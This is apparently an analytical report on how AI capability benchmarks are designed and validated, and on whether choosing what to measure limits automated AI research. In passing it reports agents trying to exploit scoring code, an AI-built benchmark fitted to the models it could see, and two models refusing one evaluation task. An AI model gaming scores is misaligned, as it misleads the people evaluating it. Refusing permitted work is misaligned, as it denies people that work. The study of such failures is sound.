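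Putting everything on one scale assumes that capability is roughly one quantity. A model that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at programming gets a single score that describes neither ability, and that score depends on which benchmarks were used. The links between benchmarks can also be weak. If model B had not been tested on the newer benchmark, the distance from A to C would depend on the difference between 98% and 99% on the older benchmark or between 1% and 2% on the newer one.

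Stitching also can't correct a score that rose for reasons other than ability. If contamination adds ten points to a model's results on several benchmarks, the index counts them as real ability. Epoch began publishing reviews of benchmark quality in October 2026, which may help keep the worst benchmarks from misleading people. The index can only keep measuring the best models if people keep supplying tests that those models sometimes fail.

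## How new benchmarks are designed

It is easy to make a test that the best models fail, because models have odd weaknesses. For a while, for example, they miscounted the r's in "strawberry". In Epoch AI's podcast on benchmarks, Greg Burnham says that many older benchmarks were like this, and that people would have learned little about anything else from seeing them solved. A useful benchmark takes more work, because its designers have to decide what a high score should mean and make sure models can't easily get one in some other way.

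### Deciding what the score should mean

Designers usually start from a broad question, such as whether AI can do AI research, learn on the fly or come up with new ideas (Epoch AI, *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026). Nobody can test these questions directly, so designers pick a narrower ability, tasks to represent it and a rule for scoring them. In GSM8K, an example from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

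Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where it applies to traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A test has low construct validity if people can do well without the ability, or badly despite having it. For instance, AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may therefore not predict how well it handles large numbers.

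Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, describe a pilot benchmark that failed badly. It tested taste in craft rather than research, such as which of two posters or book covers is better made. Three experts judged 250 pairs. The item they preferred came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would score 95.6%. A program that only searched the file names for words that hinted at the answer would score 91.2%.

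Designers can fix both problems by shuffling the order and renaming the files. But the pairs were also too easy. When the team tested five AI models with the order shuffled, the models scored between 0.948 and 0.972, and all five got every pair right outside the visual category. Designers normally want experts to agree, and these experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, but pairs that clear couldn't separate good judges from mediocre ones. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark had the opposite problem, because researchers comparing proposals hardly agreed at first. Tests of judgement need questions that are hard enough to be informative but clear enough to have an answer, and there may not be many such questions.

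Running simple programs like "always choose the first option" is an easy way to show that a test measures the wrong thing. A test that passes such checks might still measure the wrong thing, so its designers also need evidence and arguments that it measures the right one, a property called construct validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so judging a benchmark's validity is a fuzzy task.

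### Choosing the tasks

TasteVal is an example of careful benchmark design. Jaffe and Sherburn claimed to measure only experimental taste, so they had a separate model write the code. This kept coding skill out of the results, but it could have put the tested models at a disadvantage, because they never saw in detail how their experiments worked. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do everything itself, and its compute multiplier hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.80.

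Every task had to meet six criteria. Some are much easier to check than others:

| Criterion | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | No solutions online, and no high scores from simply reusing solutions to similar problems | Searches and trial runs can find leaks but can't rule them out |
| Saturation-resistant | A best possible score far beyond what experts reach | Calculation, if the data set a theoretical limit |
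| Realistic | Work like that of frontier AI research | Judgement |
| Continuous | A score on a scale rather than a pass or fail | Directly, from the scoring rule |
| Non-trivial expert scores | An expert can far exceed a naive solution within 40 hours on one H100 chip | Attempts by experts |
| Diverse | Tasks from many areas of AI research | Mostly judgement |

Scoring a benchmark by loss makes its scores continuous and helps it resist saturation. Every improvement lowers the loss, whereas the Zero Energy test has a single pass-or-fail goal. The loss can keep falling until it reaches the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and no expert gets close to that within 40 hours on one chip.

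The criteria can also conflict. A fast, precise score makes a good test, but much frontier research has no such score. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks on METR's list of 16 "messiness" factors, averaging 7.5, against about 3.7 for one of METR's own sets of tasks. These ratings depend on their judgement, and they point out that they rated their own work. They also note that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

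### Writing the scoring rule and setting the budget

TasteVal's published example task is to choose training text in nine languages, each of which counts equally in the score. Zulu therefore makes up 11% of the score but only 0.24% of the available text. If the designers had weighted languages by the amount of text, a researcher could have ignored Zulu with almost no effect on the score. Someone has to decide how much a Zulu speaker's experience of the model should matter before a computer can calculate the score.

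The scoring program also has to do what its designers intended. *ResearchGym* turns published papers into research tasks, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses several of these tasks to collect attempts by agents. For four of the tasks it uses, the automatic reward is a placeholder that responds to changes in the task's files. Separate scripts handle the research metrics, so an agent trained on the placeholder reward would learn nothing about the research goal.

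Jaffe and Sherburn use three reference points, GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0, so that their scale keeps working after models overtake people. They compare each model with the reference point closest to it in release date. If they compared every model only with the experts, a model that beat the best expert score would get credit for how quickly it reached that score, but not for going further. Opus 5.0 is about 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, so a new model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 would have a multiplier of about 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. When models far surpass Opus 5.0, the team can add another reference point without changing the old scores.

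A benchmark's budget affects which models do well. TasteVal limits chip time but does not limit reasoning within the 120 hours allowed. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, so a limit on reasoning could have changed the ranking. Designers can check some of these choices afterwards. When the team cut every run off at 10 chip-hours instead of 40, the models' order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. A developer who only wants to rank models could therefore use a quarter of the chip time. The shorter budget made progress over time look slower, though, so it would be worse for forecasting.

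### Measuring people

A score of 0.8 is easier to interpret if readers know how well a person would do. Measuring human performance was probably the most expensive part of TasteVal. The 24 expert attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, including chip time and the coding model, or about $219,000 in total. Designing and building the eight tasks took about 30 hours each, or 240 hours in total. That work cost about $29,000 at $119 an hour, the rate the team uses for its experts' salaries.

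Designers have to decide who counts as an expert and how much help to give them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited people with experience directly related to each task and paid them to read the literature for 4 to 16 hours first. They also used the best attempt at each task as the baseline, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's attempt. But the experts had to get used to an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor that checks experiment descriptions rejected theirs much more often than those of recent models. Their rate of rejected proposals fell by 69% between the first and last ten chip-hours. Rejections used no chip time, but they suggest that the experts were still learning the system when they began.

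Using published results is cheaper because nobody has to recruit experts. *ResearchGym* (2026) takes its tasks from award-winning papers and uses each paper's own metrics. Existing methods provide the lower reference point, and the paper's solution provides a rough upper one. However, the upper point shows what exceptional research can achieve rather than what a competent researcher would do in a day.

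### Trying to break the test

Before the experts started, each TasteVal task had to pass three checks. The team compared the written plan with the six criteria before anyone built the task. It then had agents try the task and looked for bad solutions that scored well, good ones that scored badly, technical faults, early saturation and ways to break the rules. In the last check, a person tried to cheat or exploit the scoring code and then solved the task honestly. AI models also tried to break the tasks. The team revised or dropped any task that failed. After the experts finished, the team froze the tasks so that later models would face the same test.

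These checks reduce mistakes but can't rule them out. The judgments of the monitor that reviewed experiment descriptions matched the authors' labels on all 30 labelled examples, but its error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Some problems appear only when new models are tested. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks, so their scores come from the other seven.

### Deciding what to keep secret

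When designers keep a benchmark's tasks secret, as TasteVal's do, outsiders can't judge whether the tasks are realistic or look for broken ones the way OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-bench Verified. The designers also have to trust AI companies not to train on the tasks, which pass through a company's servers whenever someone tests its models there.

Another option is to keep replacing the tasks. *ResearchGym* uses papers published after the models' training data ends. This works only until the next models come out. Epoch AI found that newer models had probably already seen the method that its test of invention required. Replacing tasks also makes it harder to compare results from different years, unless some models are tested on both versions. A third approach is to hide the subject. Epoch AI doesn't name the game used in one of its puzzle benchmarks, so that developers can't easily train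 for it. Models have improved at these puzzles anyway, which suggests that they are getting better at unfamiliar problems.

### Harder and more realistic tests

Testing on real work avoids some doubts about construct validity, because people actually need the tasks done. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Recent benchmarks that use real work include the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. The Remote Labor Index takes projects from the freelancing site Upwork. Human graders see the customer's request, the work the customer accepted and the AI's version, then decide whether the AI's version would have satisfied the customer. APEX-Agents covers law, consulting and banking. A language model grades the answers using detailed rubrics, for example taking off a point if an answer doesn't say whether a particular contract clause was breached.

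Human grading is slow and expensive, while model grading is cheap but harder to trust. Burnham thinks detailed rubrics could work, but has doubts about letting models make vague judgements of quality. Testers can sometimes use existing human judges. When Google entered the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest's own judges scored its solutions. AI-written papers could go through ordinary peer review, though reviewers are already in short supply. Collecting tasks from people's current work may also be cheaper. An engineer can save a copy of the code before starting a job, give an agent the same job afterwards and compare the results. Someone who has just done the work can usually judge another attempt quickly.

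A benchmark made of real tasks can still differ from a real job. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, the model receives all the documents it needs and has to produce a single finished product. Burnham argues that a high score shows that people can hand tasks like these to AI, but not that AI can replace the people who do them. A realistic test of capability research would be even more expensive. Epoch AI points out that the most important work takes place inside AI companies and uses huge numbers of chips, and outsiders would struggle to learn what that work involves and to pay for a test of it.

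Benchmarks made of open problems don't require keeping answers secret, because nobody knows the answers yet. In Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the mathematician who contributes each problem also writes a program to check solutions. Suitable problems are hard to find because they have to be unsolved, interesting and easy to check. A difficult problem also gives no information about progress until a model solves it. OpenAI's October results suggest that a collection of open problems may not stay unsolved for long.

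Longer tasks can include fuzzy decisions that nobody has to grade. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, using only the documentation and a working copy that it can run. Automatic tests compare the two programs' outputs, but the model has to organise a large codebase well enough to finish it. Tom Adamczewski, who leads the work at Epoch, chose this design partly because he could make the tasks harder by using bigger programs. Even so, models could do many of his early tasks before the benchmark came out. Stewart reported in July 2026 that the best model scored 56%, after runs that could last weeks.

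MirrorCode tests a model's judgement about how to build a program but not about what to build, because the original program fully specifies what the new one should do. Longer research tasks can test more of a model's judgement, but only if poor decisions noticeably lower the final score.

Long projects also take time to prepare, and models may become able to solve them before they are ready. Burnham recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest. If the models solve them, the designers have lost little time.

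### How much of this AI can do

AI already writes much of the code for new benchmarks. Adamczewski guesses that it makes development about twice as fast, but warns that people are bad at estimating this. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for one of Epoch's chess benchmarks, while Burnham looked at the puzzles and said what was wrong with them. In the podcast, which Epoch recorded before MirrorCode came out in June 2026, both said models were much less useful for choosing tasks. Burnham wasn't impressed by the open problems they suggested. Adamczewski thought they were bad at judging which programs would suit MirrorCode, though newer models were improving and could give him long lists to choose from.

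In some projects, AI writes the tasks within limits that people set. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) had a language model turn job advertisements into 30 machine-learning research tasks. People chose the three industries, and every task required the same set of files, including a report and figures. Goldie and colleagues had DiscoGen to assemble tasks automatically but still designed a small set by hand for testing agents.

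*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to write new tasks based on human-made benchmarks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. Each model wrote 50 tasks per field, including the data and the answers, and then tried to solve each of its own tasks several times. If it succeeded too easily, it revised the task, for up to ten rounds. One task originally required counting molecules by counting their distinct tags. The revised version added realistic errors to the tags, so that simply counting them gave the wrong answer, and all three attempts at it failed.

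The new tasks were harder. In materials science, ten models averaged 95.7% on the human-made benchmark but 70.2% on Opus 4.8's tasks and 77.6% on Sol's. However, a task can also be hard because its reference answer is wrong. Suppose 10% of draft tasks have a wrong reference answer, which the solver never gives, and the solver also fails 20% of the sound tasks. If the designers keep only the tasks that the solver fails, 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.18) ≈ 36% of them will have wrong reference answers. Kim and colleagues guard against this by having a judge check that each task has a clear, gradable answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 94% on Sol's tasks, so probably few of those have wrong reference answers. The evidence is weaker for Opus 4.8's tasks, where the best score was about 82%. The two models that wrote the tasks also rated their quality, and even they rated the new materials-science tasks as less verifiable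 than the human-made ones.

Making tasks harder for one model also distorts comparisons between models. Of the ten models, Opus 4.8 ranked fourth on the tasks made harder for Sol but seventh on its own, while Sol ranked third on Opus 4.8's tasks but sixth on its own. The newer Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 19.5 points on Opus 4.8's tasks, which the team presents as a sign of how quickly new models catch up, but by only 6.6 points on Sol's tasks. Much of the 19.5-point lead therefore probably comes from choosing tasks that Opus 4.8 had failed.

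The team didn't test whether scores on the new tasks predict performance elsewhere, but its results allow a rough check. In computational biology, the ten models rank in much the same order on both sets of generated tasks as on the human-made benchmark, with a rank correlation of about 0.76. This is encouraging, but the new tasks drew on the old ones, and some of the human-made benchmark's scores came from runs with different settings.

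Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, asked five AI models to build cheap substitutes for two expensive coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each builder had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a scoring program. It could see how seven models had done on the original benchmark and try its own tasks on those models. To test how well each substitute predicted results on the original, the researchers used it to rank the seven models and three others that the builder hadn't seen.

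The best substitute for Terminal-Bench put 69% of the pairs of models in the right order, and the best for SWE-bench Verified put 62% in the right order. Guessing would get about 50%, and the average of all ten substitutes was only 53%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version of SWE-bench Verified ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the seven models it had worked with, but only 14% of pairs that included a new model. It had apparently fitted its test to those seven. With only ten models to rank, luck could explain much of the difference between builders. SWE-bench Verified is also a poor standard because it has broken tasks and leaked answers, so a good new test might rank models differently, but the results for Terminal-Bench were hardly better.

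People chose the benchmarks to imitate, the models to rank and the goal of matching the old rankings, so the builders didn't have to decide what was worth measuring. Burnham guessed that it would be six months to three years, probably towards the longer end, before someone could simply ask an AI for a benchmark in a given field. The builders were all older than Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so repeating the experiment with current models would be a good way to see how quickly AI's ability to build benchmarks is changing.

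## The argument that progress depends on choosing what to measure

When AI models built cheap versions of two coding benchmarks, people had already decided that coding was worth testing. Sceptics about automated research think such decisions are the hard part, and that raising scores can't replace making them. Their argument has six premises:

1. Every measure of capability is a proxy that somebody chose.
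2. Proxies expire, because models saturate them, game them or learn the answers.
3. Continued progress therefore needs new proxies.
4. No score shows promptly whether a new proxy was a good choice.
5. Models trained on crisp tasks don't learn to make this choice fast enough.
6. People therefore have to make it, and they slow the research down.

The first three claims are the least controversial, since even very good benchmarks last only a year or two. Some people think training loss is an exception that doesn't expire. Someone could accept all six claims and still expect AI to make research ten times faster, because the argument doesn't specify how much people slow research down.

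### Who makes the argument

In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argues for the first three premises. For decades, researchers invented methods, showed that they raised benchmark scores, and made harder benchmarks when the old ones became too easy. Inventing methods was the difficult part and earned most of the credit. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had over 160,000 citations when Yao wrote, while the report on its main benchmark had about 1,300.

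Yao thinks the general recipe of pretraining, scale and reasoning has made deciding what models should learn to do more important than inventing ways to teach them. A new method for one task might improve results by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without targeting the task. Choosing what models should learn takes skills that Yao compares to a product manager's.

Yao's main complaint is that benchmarks share assumptions researchers rarely question. One is that a model receives a task, works alone and gets a score, whereas a customer service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Another is that tasks are independent. A software engineer gets better at working on a codebase over months, but a benchmark that starts over with each task can't reward this learning. Writing harder questions wouldn't fix either problem. Yao suspects that such mismatches explain why AI had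 beaten people at so many exams by 2025 without much visible effect on the economy.

However, Yao doesn't argue that AI can't learn to choose measures. Yao also predicts that the recipe will solve most new tasks once people have defined them, which is close to what supporters of automation believe.

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues are more doubtful about what AI can do, and argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that raising a fixed score isn't enough for open-ended research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that some bottlenecks become visible only when they start to block progress. For example, it wasn't clear how much high-quality reinforcement learning environments would matter until they proved useful. But the team concedes that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research,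 or whether the skills it tested are on the critical path.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that agents do well at improving one metric, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says that over 90% of the challenge in training a model well after pretraining is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. A developer could train on a weighted sum of the metrics, but someone would have to set the weights.

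Two other papers describe the same problem more generally. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, evaluation is the bottleneck that recurs everywhere, and training models on their own output works for code and mathematics but degrades where nobody can check the answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions several possibilities, one of which is that self-improvement could fizzle out because good enough feedback can't be scaled up fast enough.

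### When a better theory scores worse

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the history of science to argue that people often can't recognise a good direction by its early results. When Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the planets move around the sun, his model was no simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. Patel says its predictions were less accurate, while historians often describe the two models as about equally accurate. Either way, accuracy gave astronomers no reason to switch. If the Earth moved, nearby stars should have seemed to shift slightly over the year, but nobody managed to measure this shift until 1838.

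An AI rewarded in 1543 for predicting the positions of planets would probably have kept adjusting Ptolemy's model. Astronomers accepted Copernicus's model, after Kepler and Newton had developed it further, long before stellar parallax was first measured in 1838, so they must have relied on more than a score. Even early on, Copernicus's model explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy's needed a special addition for this. The new model therefore looked better when judged by what it explained than by how many errors it made. Patel thinks scientists don't understand this kind of judgement well enough to turn it into a training signal.

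The same response to a failed prediction can also be right in one case and wrong in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's deviation from its predicted path but found no planet. Einstein's theory of gravity explained the deviation in 1915.

Capability researchers don't usually have to wait that long, because they can build a model and test it. But machine learning has had a milder version of the problem. For years, neural networks often scored worse than other methods, and only a few researchers kept working on them. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. Supporters of automation can point out that a score persuaded the field. Sceptics can answer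 that someone first had to choose to build ImageNet, and that other people had to keep working on neural networks despite years of disappointing scores. Both are right, which suggests that scores are more useful for confirming a good direction than for finding one early.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the clearest case of a new measure changing language models. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next token of internet text, which made it knowledgeable but not very good at doing what people asked. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues instead measured which answers people preferred (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

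The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, and ranked answers written by models. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples. It then trained a reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model would score highly.

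People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. Yet without an extra correction, InstructGPT's training lowered scores on several established benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. A developer who judged the models only by those benchmarks could have rejected the one people preferred.

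The team also trained on the older measures, fine-tuning the full GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two large collections of public benchmark tasks, FLAN and T0. People preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues explain that public benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

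Sceptics conclude from this that choosing a better measure can achieve more than making a model over a hundred times larger. Supporters of automation note that the new measure was immediately expressed as a number, which ordinary training then raised. They can add that FLAN and T0 improved on plain GPT-3, so even training on unrepresentative tasks helped.

The comparison favours the sceptics, because it judges GPT-3 by a measure OpenAI hadn't trained it on. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT hadn't just learned the tastes of the people who supplied its training data. The small InstructGPT made better use of the abilities it already had, but it probably didn't know more than GPT-3 or reason better. Whether that counts as a gain in capability depends on the definition, though the distinction probably matters little to a customer who gets a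 better answer from a much cheaper model.

It is also hard to say how much work went into choosing the measure, because the decision to measure preferences developed over years of ordinary research rather than from a single insight. The method built on 2017 research with simulated robots and video games, and on later work with text summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then had to make many smaller choices. They told contractors to put helpfulness first during training when it conflicted with avoiding harm, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

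### Benchmarks frozen at the end of 2021

Suppose that nobody could add a new measure after 31 December 2021, but developers had unlimited computing power to improve models' results on the existing ones. They would also get fresh questions of the same kinds, so that models couldn't just memorise answers. The measures would include school and contest mathematics, short programming exercises, exam questions, translation and the loss on ordinary text.

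Sceptics would expect models to become nearly perfect at short, self-contained questions and then stop improving in useful ways. No score would reward a model for asking a customer what they meant, or for working on a large codebase for hours, since SWE-bench appeared only in 2023. The FLAN and T0 results are a small real example, because training on the benchmark tasks of the time left models well behind InstructGPT.

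Supporters of automation would expect much more to carry over. Ouyang and colleagues trained the FLAN and T0 versions to imitate existing answers, a far weaker method than reinforcement learning on problems that require long reasoning. The mathematics and programming tests of 2021 were already crisp enough for reinforcement learning. Yao's example of a general model improving by 30% on a task its developers had not targeted also supports this side, as does the progress of OpenAI's models from contest problems to unsolved ones.

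The frozen benchmarks would probably have been enough to produce good reasoning models. Making those models useful for long projects would have been harder, because skills transfer only partly between kinds of tasks, as Yin and colleagues found with mathematics and conversation. Developers would also have struggled to notice further improvements. If two models scored 99% on every test, a developer would have no good way to tell which could manage a week's work.

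Researchers could run a modest version of this experiment by taking a model pretrained only on text from before 2022, training it with reinforcement learning on the kinds of task that had benchmarks by then, and testing it on the agent benchmarks of 2026. The older text matters because recent web pages contain many answers by later models, and pretraining on those would teach the model newer skills. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks would count against the idea that AI progress has a speed limit. A strong result on the 2026 benchmarks would be similar evidence.

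### Measures that might not need replacing

One reply from supporters of automation is that the loss on ordinary text is so general that it doesn't need replacing. Predicting all kinds of text well requires many different skills, and the loss can keep falling long after models have saturated a benchmark. Developers improved language models for years mainly by lowering this loss.

Interconnects accepts that the loss will continue to fall but questions whether users will value the result, since there has long been a gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that people find more productive. For example, in the first stage of InstructGPT's training, the loss on validation data stopped improving after one pass through the example answers, but the team trained for 16 passes because longer training produced answers that people preferred. This shows that a lower loss isn't always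 better when the goal is to write good answers. It doesn't show that pretraining loss is a bad guide, because this loss was measured on a small set of examples rather than in pretraining.

Someone also has to choose the text used to measure the loss, as TasteVal's designers did when they chose its nine languages. The reply therefore seems right for much of pretraining but much weaker for later training.

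Another reply is that the choice of benchmark hardly matters, because scores tend to rise together. If one general ability drives most of them, almost any hard test will do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *EvalResearchBench*. They had AI agents build evaluations that gave 13 models one score each for coding, office work and reasoning, then compared the resulting rankings with those from 14 established benchmarks. The benchmarks disagree somewhat with each other, so even an ideal evaluation could have matched their ordering of only about 91% of pairs of models, though that is still a lot of agreement. The best evaluations that agents built matched about 75%.

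This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the 13 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-6 Astra, and almost any test can tell those apart. A developer usually has to choose between two similar versions of one model, where benchmarks are much more likely to conflict. Scores may also rise together because companies work on many abilities at once. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* observes that popular benchmarks reflect what developers are training for in each period. If a company trained for just one score, the others might stop rising with it, as some did when OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences.

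### Letting later results judge the choice

A company can also use later usage or revenue to judge whether it chose the right measures, just as it can use them to check whether its models are really improving. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method similar to InstructGPT's and released it in November 2022. Its popularity was strong evidence that human preferences had been worth measuring.

But such evidence is scarce and arrives slowly. A company that changed its main measures four times a year, and could judge each change a year later, would collect fewer than 40 examples in a decade. By contrast, Tong and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of pairs of papers to train a model to predict citations. Forty examples might help experienced managers, but they would be far too few to train a model well.

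Competition can provide more examples, because many companies make different choices at the same time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, such as ones that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel takes this as a sign that models are still far from learning as people do, since a human-like learner wouldn't need someone to prepare each skill in advance. The supply chain also suggests that AI companies can buy much of the work of turning a goal into a score from many suppliers working in parallel, though someone still has to decide which environments to buy.

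So far, the evidence is mostly against the idea that models will simply learn to choose measures as they improve. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested seven frontier models on 36 long research tasks, concludes that agents work more like engineering optimisers than fully autonomous researchers. The tests of research taste and the shadow evaluations support the same conclusion.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that research taste may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny. It reports that every capability Anthropic can measure, including fuzzier ones such as code quality, has followed the same upward curve. This argument from past trends is reasonable, but it covers only what Anthropic can measure, and the ability to choose good measures is unusually hard to measure. OpenAI seems to expect models to acquire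 at least part of this ability soon. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 would set its own research questions, while the company's present "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks.

### People making the choices that remain

If models never learn to choose measures well, supporters of automation can reply that people will keep choosing them, and that this won't slow research much because it is such a small part of the work. Anthropic estimates that setting research directions is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and Leike gives a similarly small estimate for his own team in *Alignment is not solved*.

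Much of the rest of the work in research is easier to automate than a whole research project. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists time-consuming tasks such as looking for bugs, spotting anomalies in data and monitoring experiments. Developers can create many labelled examples or rewards for these tasks, or train models on records of what their own researchers type.

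Amdahl's law shows how much this would help. If choosing what to measure takes a share f of the work and runs no faster, while everything else runs s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

With f = 5% and s = 100, the work takes 0.05 + 0.95/100 = 0.0595 of its former time, so it is about 17 times faster. With f = 30%, it takes 0.307 of its former time and is only about 3 times faster.

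| Share of the original work that is choosing | Speed-up if the rest runs 100 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time | Share of the new, shorter time that is choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 84% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 98% |

A "single-digit fraction" therefore covers everything from a tenfold to a fiftyfold speed-up. Once the rest of the work is fast, speeding it up further hardly helps. With a share of 5%, raising s from 100 to 1,000 increases the overall speed-up only from 17 to just under 20. Keeping s at 100 and using AI to halve the time people spend choosing measures would increase it to 29. Better tools for the people who choose measures could therefore be very valuable, even if models can't choose them alone.

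Lambert doubts that people could direct so much work. A researcher gains a great deal from running three or four agents, but fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents could plan many of those tasks themselves, as Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents did once people set the goal and the score. But people would still have to check the results, and Anthropic expects human review of code to become a bottleneck if people can't keep up with what its models write.

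The calculation also assumes that everything except choosing what to measure can run 100 times faster. This is unlikely, because experiments need chips, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink. Suppose choosing takes 5% of the time, waiting for experiments takes 20%, and only the remaining 75% runs 100 times faster. Research would then be 3.9 times faster overall, or 4.8 times faster if choosing took no time. In this example, the sceptics would be right that progress isn't explosive, but mostly because of the wait for experiments.

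The amount of work is not fixed either. A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, so good judgement can partly make up for slow execution. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* responds that the slowest step still limits the whole process. If good tests get harder to design as models improve, each new advance will need more human work than the last, and the human share of the work will grow.

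### Finding the share

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Nobody has published a good estimate of that share for choosing what to measure in capability research.

The existing estimates measure different things. The AI consultant Hamel Husain, whom Willison quotes, says that 60–80% of development time on his projects went to error analysis and evaluation. If none of that work could go faster, AI would speed up the projects by less than a factor of two. But Husain builds products rather than frontier models, and most of this time is spent looking at what went wrong, which AI can help with. Anthropic's single-digit figure covers only setting directions. The share would be much larger if it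 included the whole process of discovering that a measure is misleading, rather than only the decision to replace it.

OpenAI has classified the text its coding agents produce by type of research work, using six phases that Epoch AI defined: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Only a minimal fraction of the text is high-level planning. This shows what work people hand over to agents, but not how long they spend planning themselves. To find the share of research time spent choosing measures, a company would have to record its researchers' time, including when they choose measures during other work. For example, when OpenAI's team rewrote its instructions to contractors, a simple log would probably have listed this as data collection.

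The record would also have to cover the period before automation. Amdahl's law uses a task's share of the original work, but its share of current work rises as everything else speeds up. If a survey in 2026 found that researchers spent half their time choosing what to measure, the original share might still have been as low as 1%, as the first row of the table shows.

Counting the hours people spend choosing measures isn't enough either, because a decision that takes an hour may hold up a project for two weeks. A company would need to know how long projects wait for these decisions, and how often a given amount of progress makes a new measure necessary. It would also have to test whether people are needed to make them. It could let agents choose the measures for some teams and people choose them for others, give every team the same computing power, and compare their models a year later by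 how much customers use them. With ten teams on each side, the experiment would be expensive and detect only a large difference.

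## What measured speed-ups and forecasts say

No company has published an experiment like that, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing figures on how much AI speeds up their research. Many of these figures come from crisp tasks, so even a large speed-up may not mean AI has taken over any fuzzy work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as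 fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

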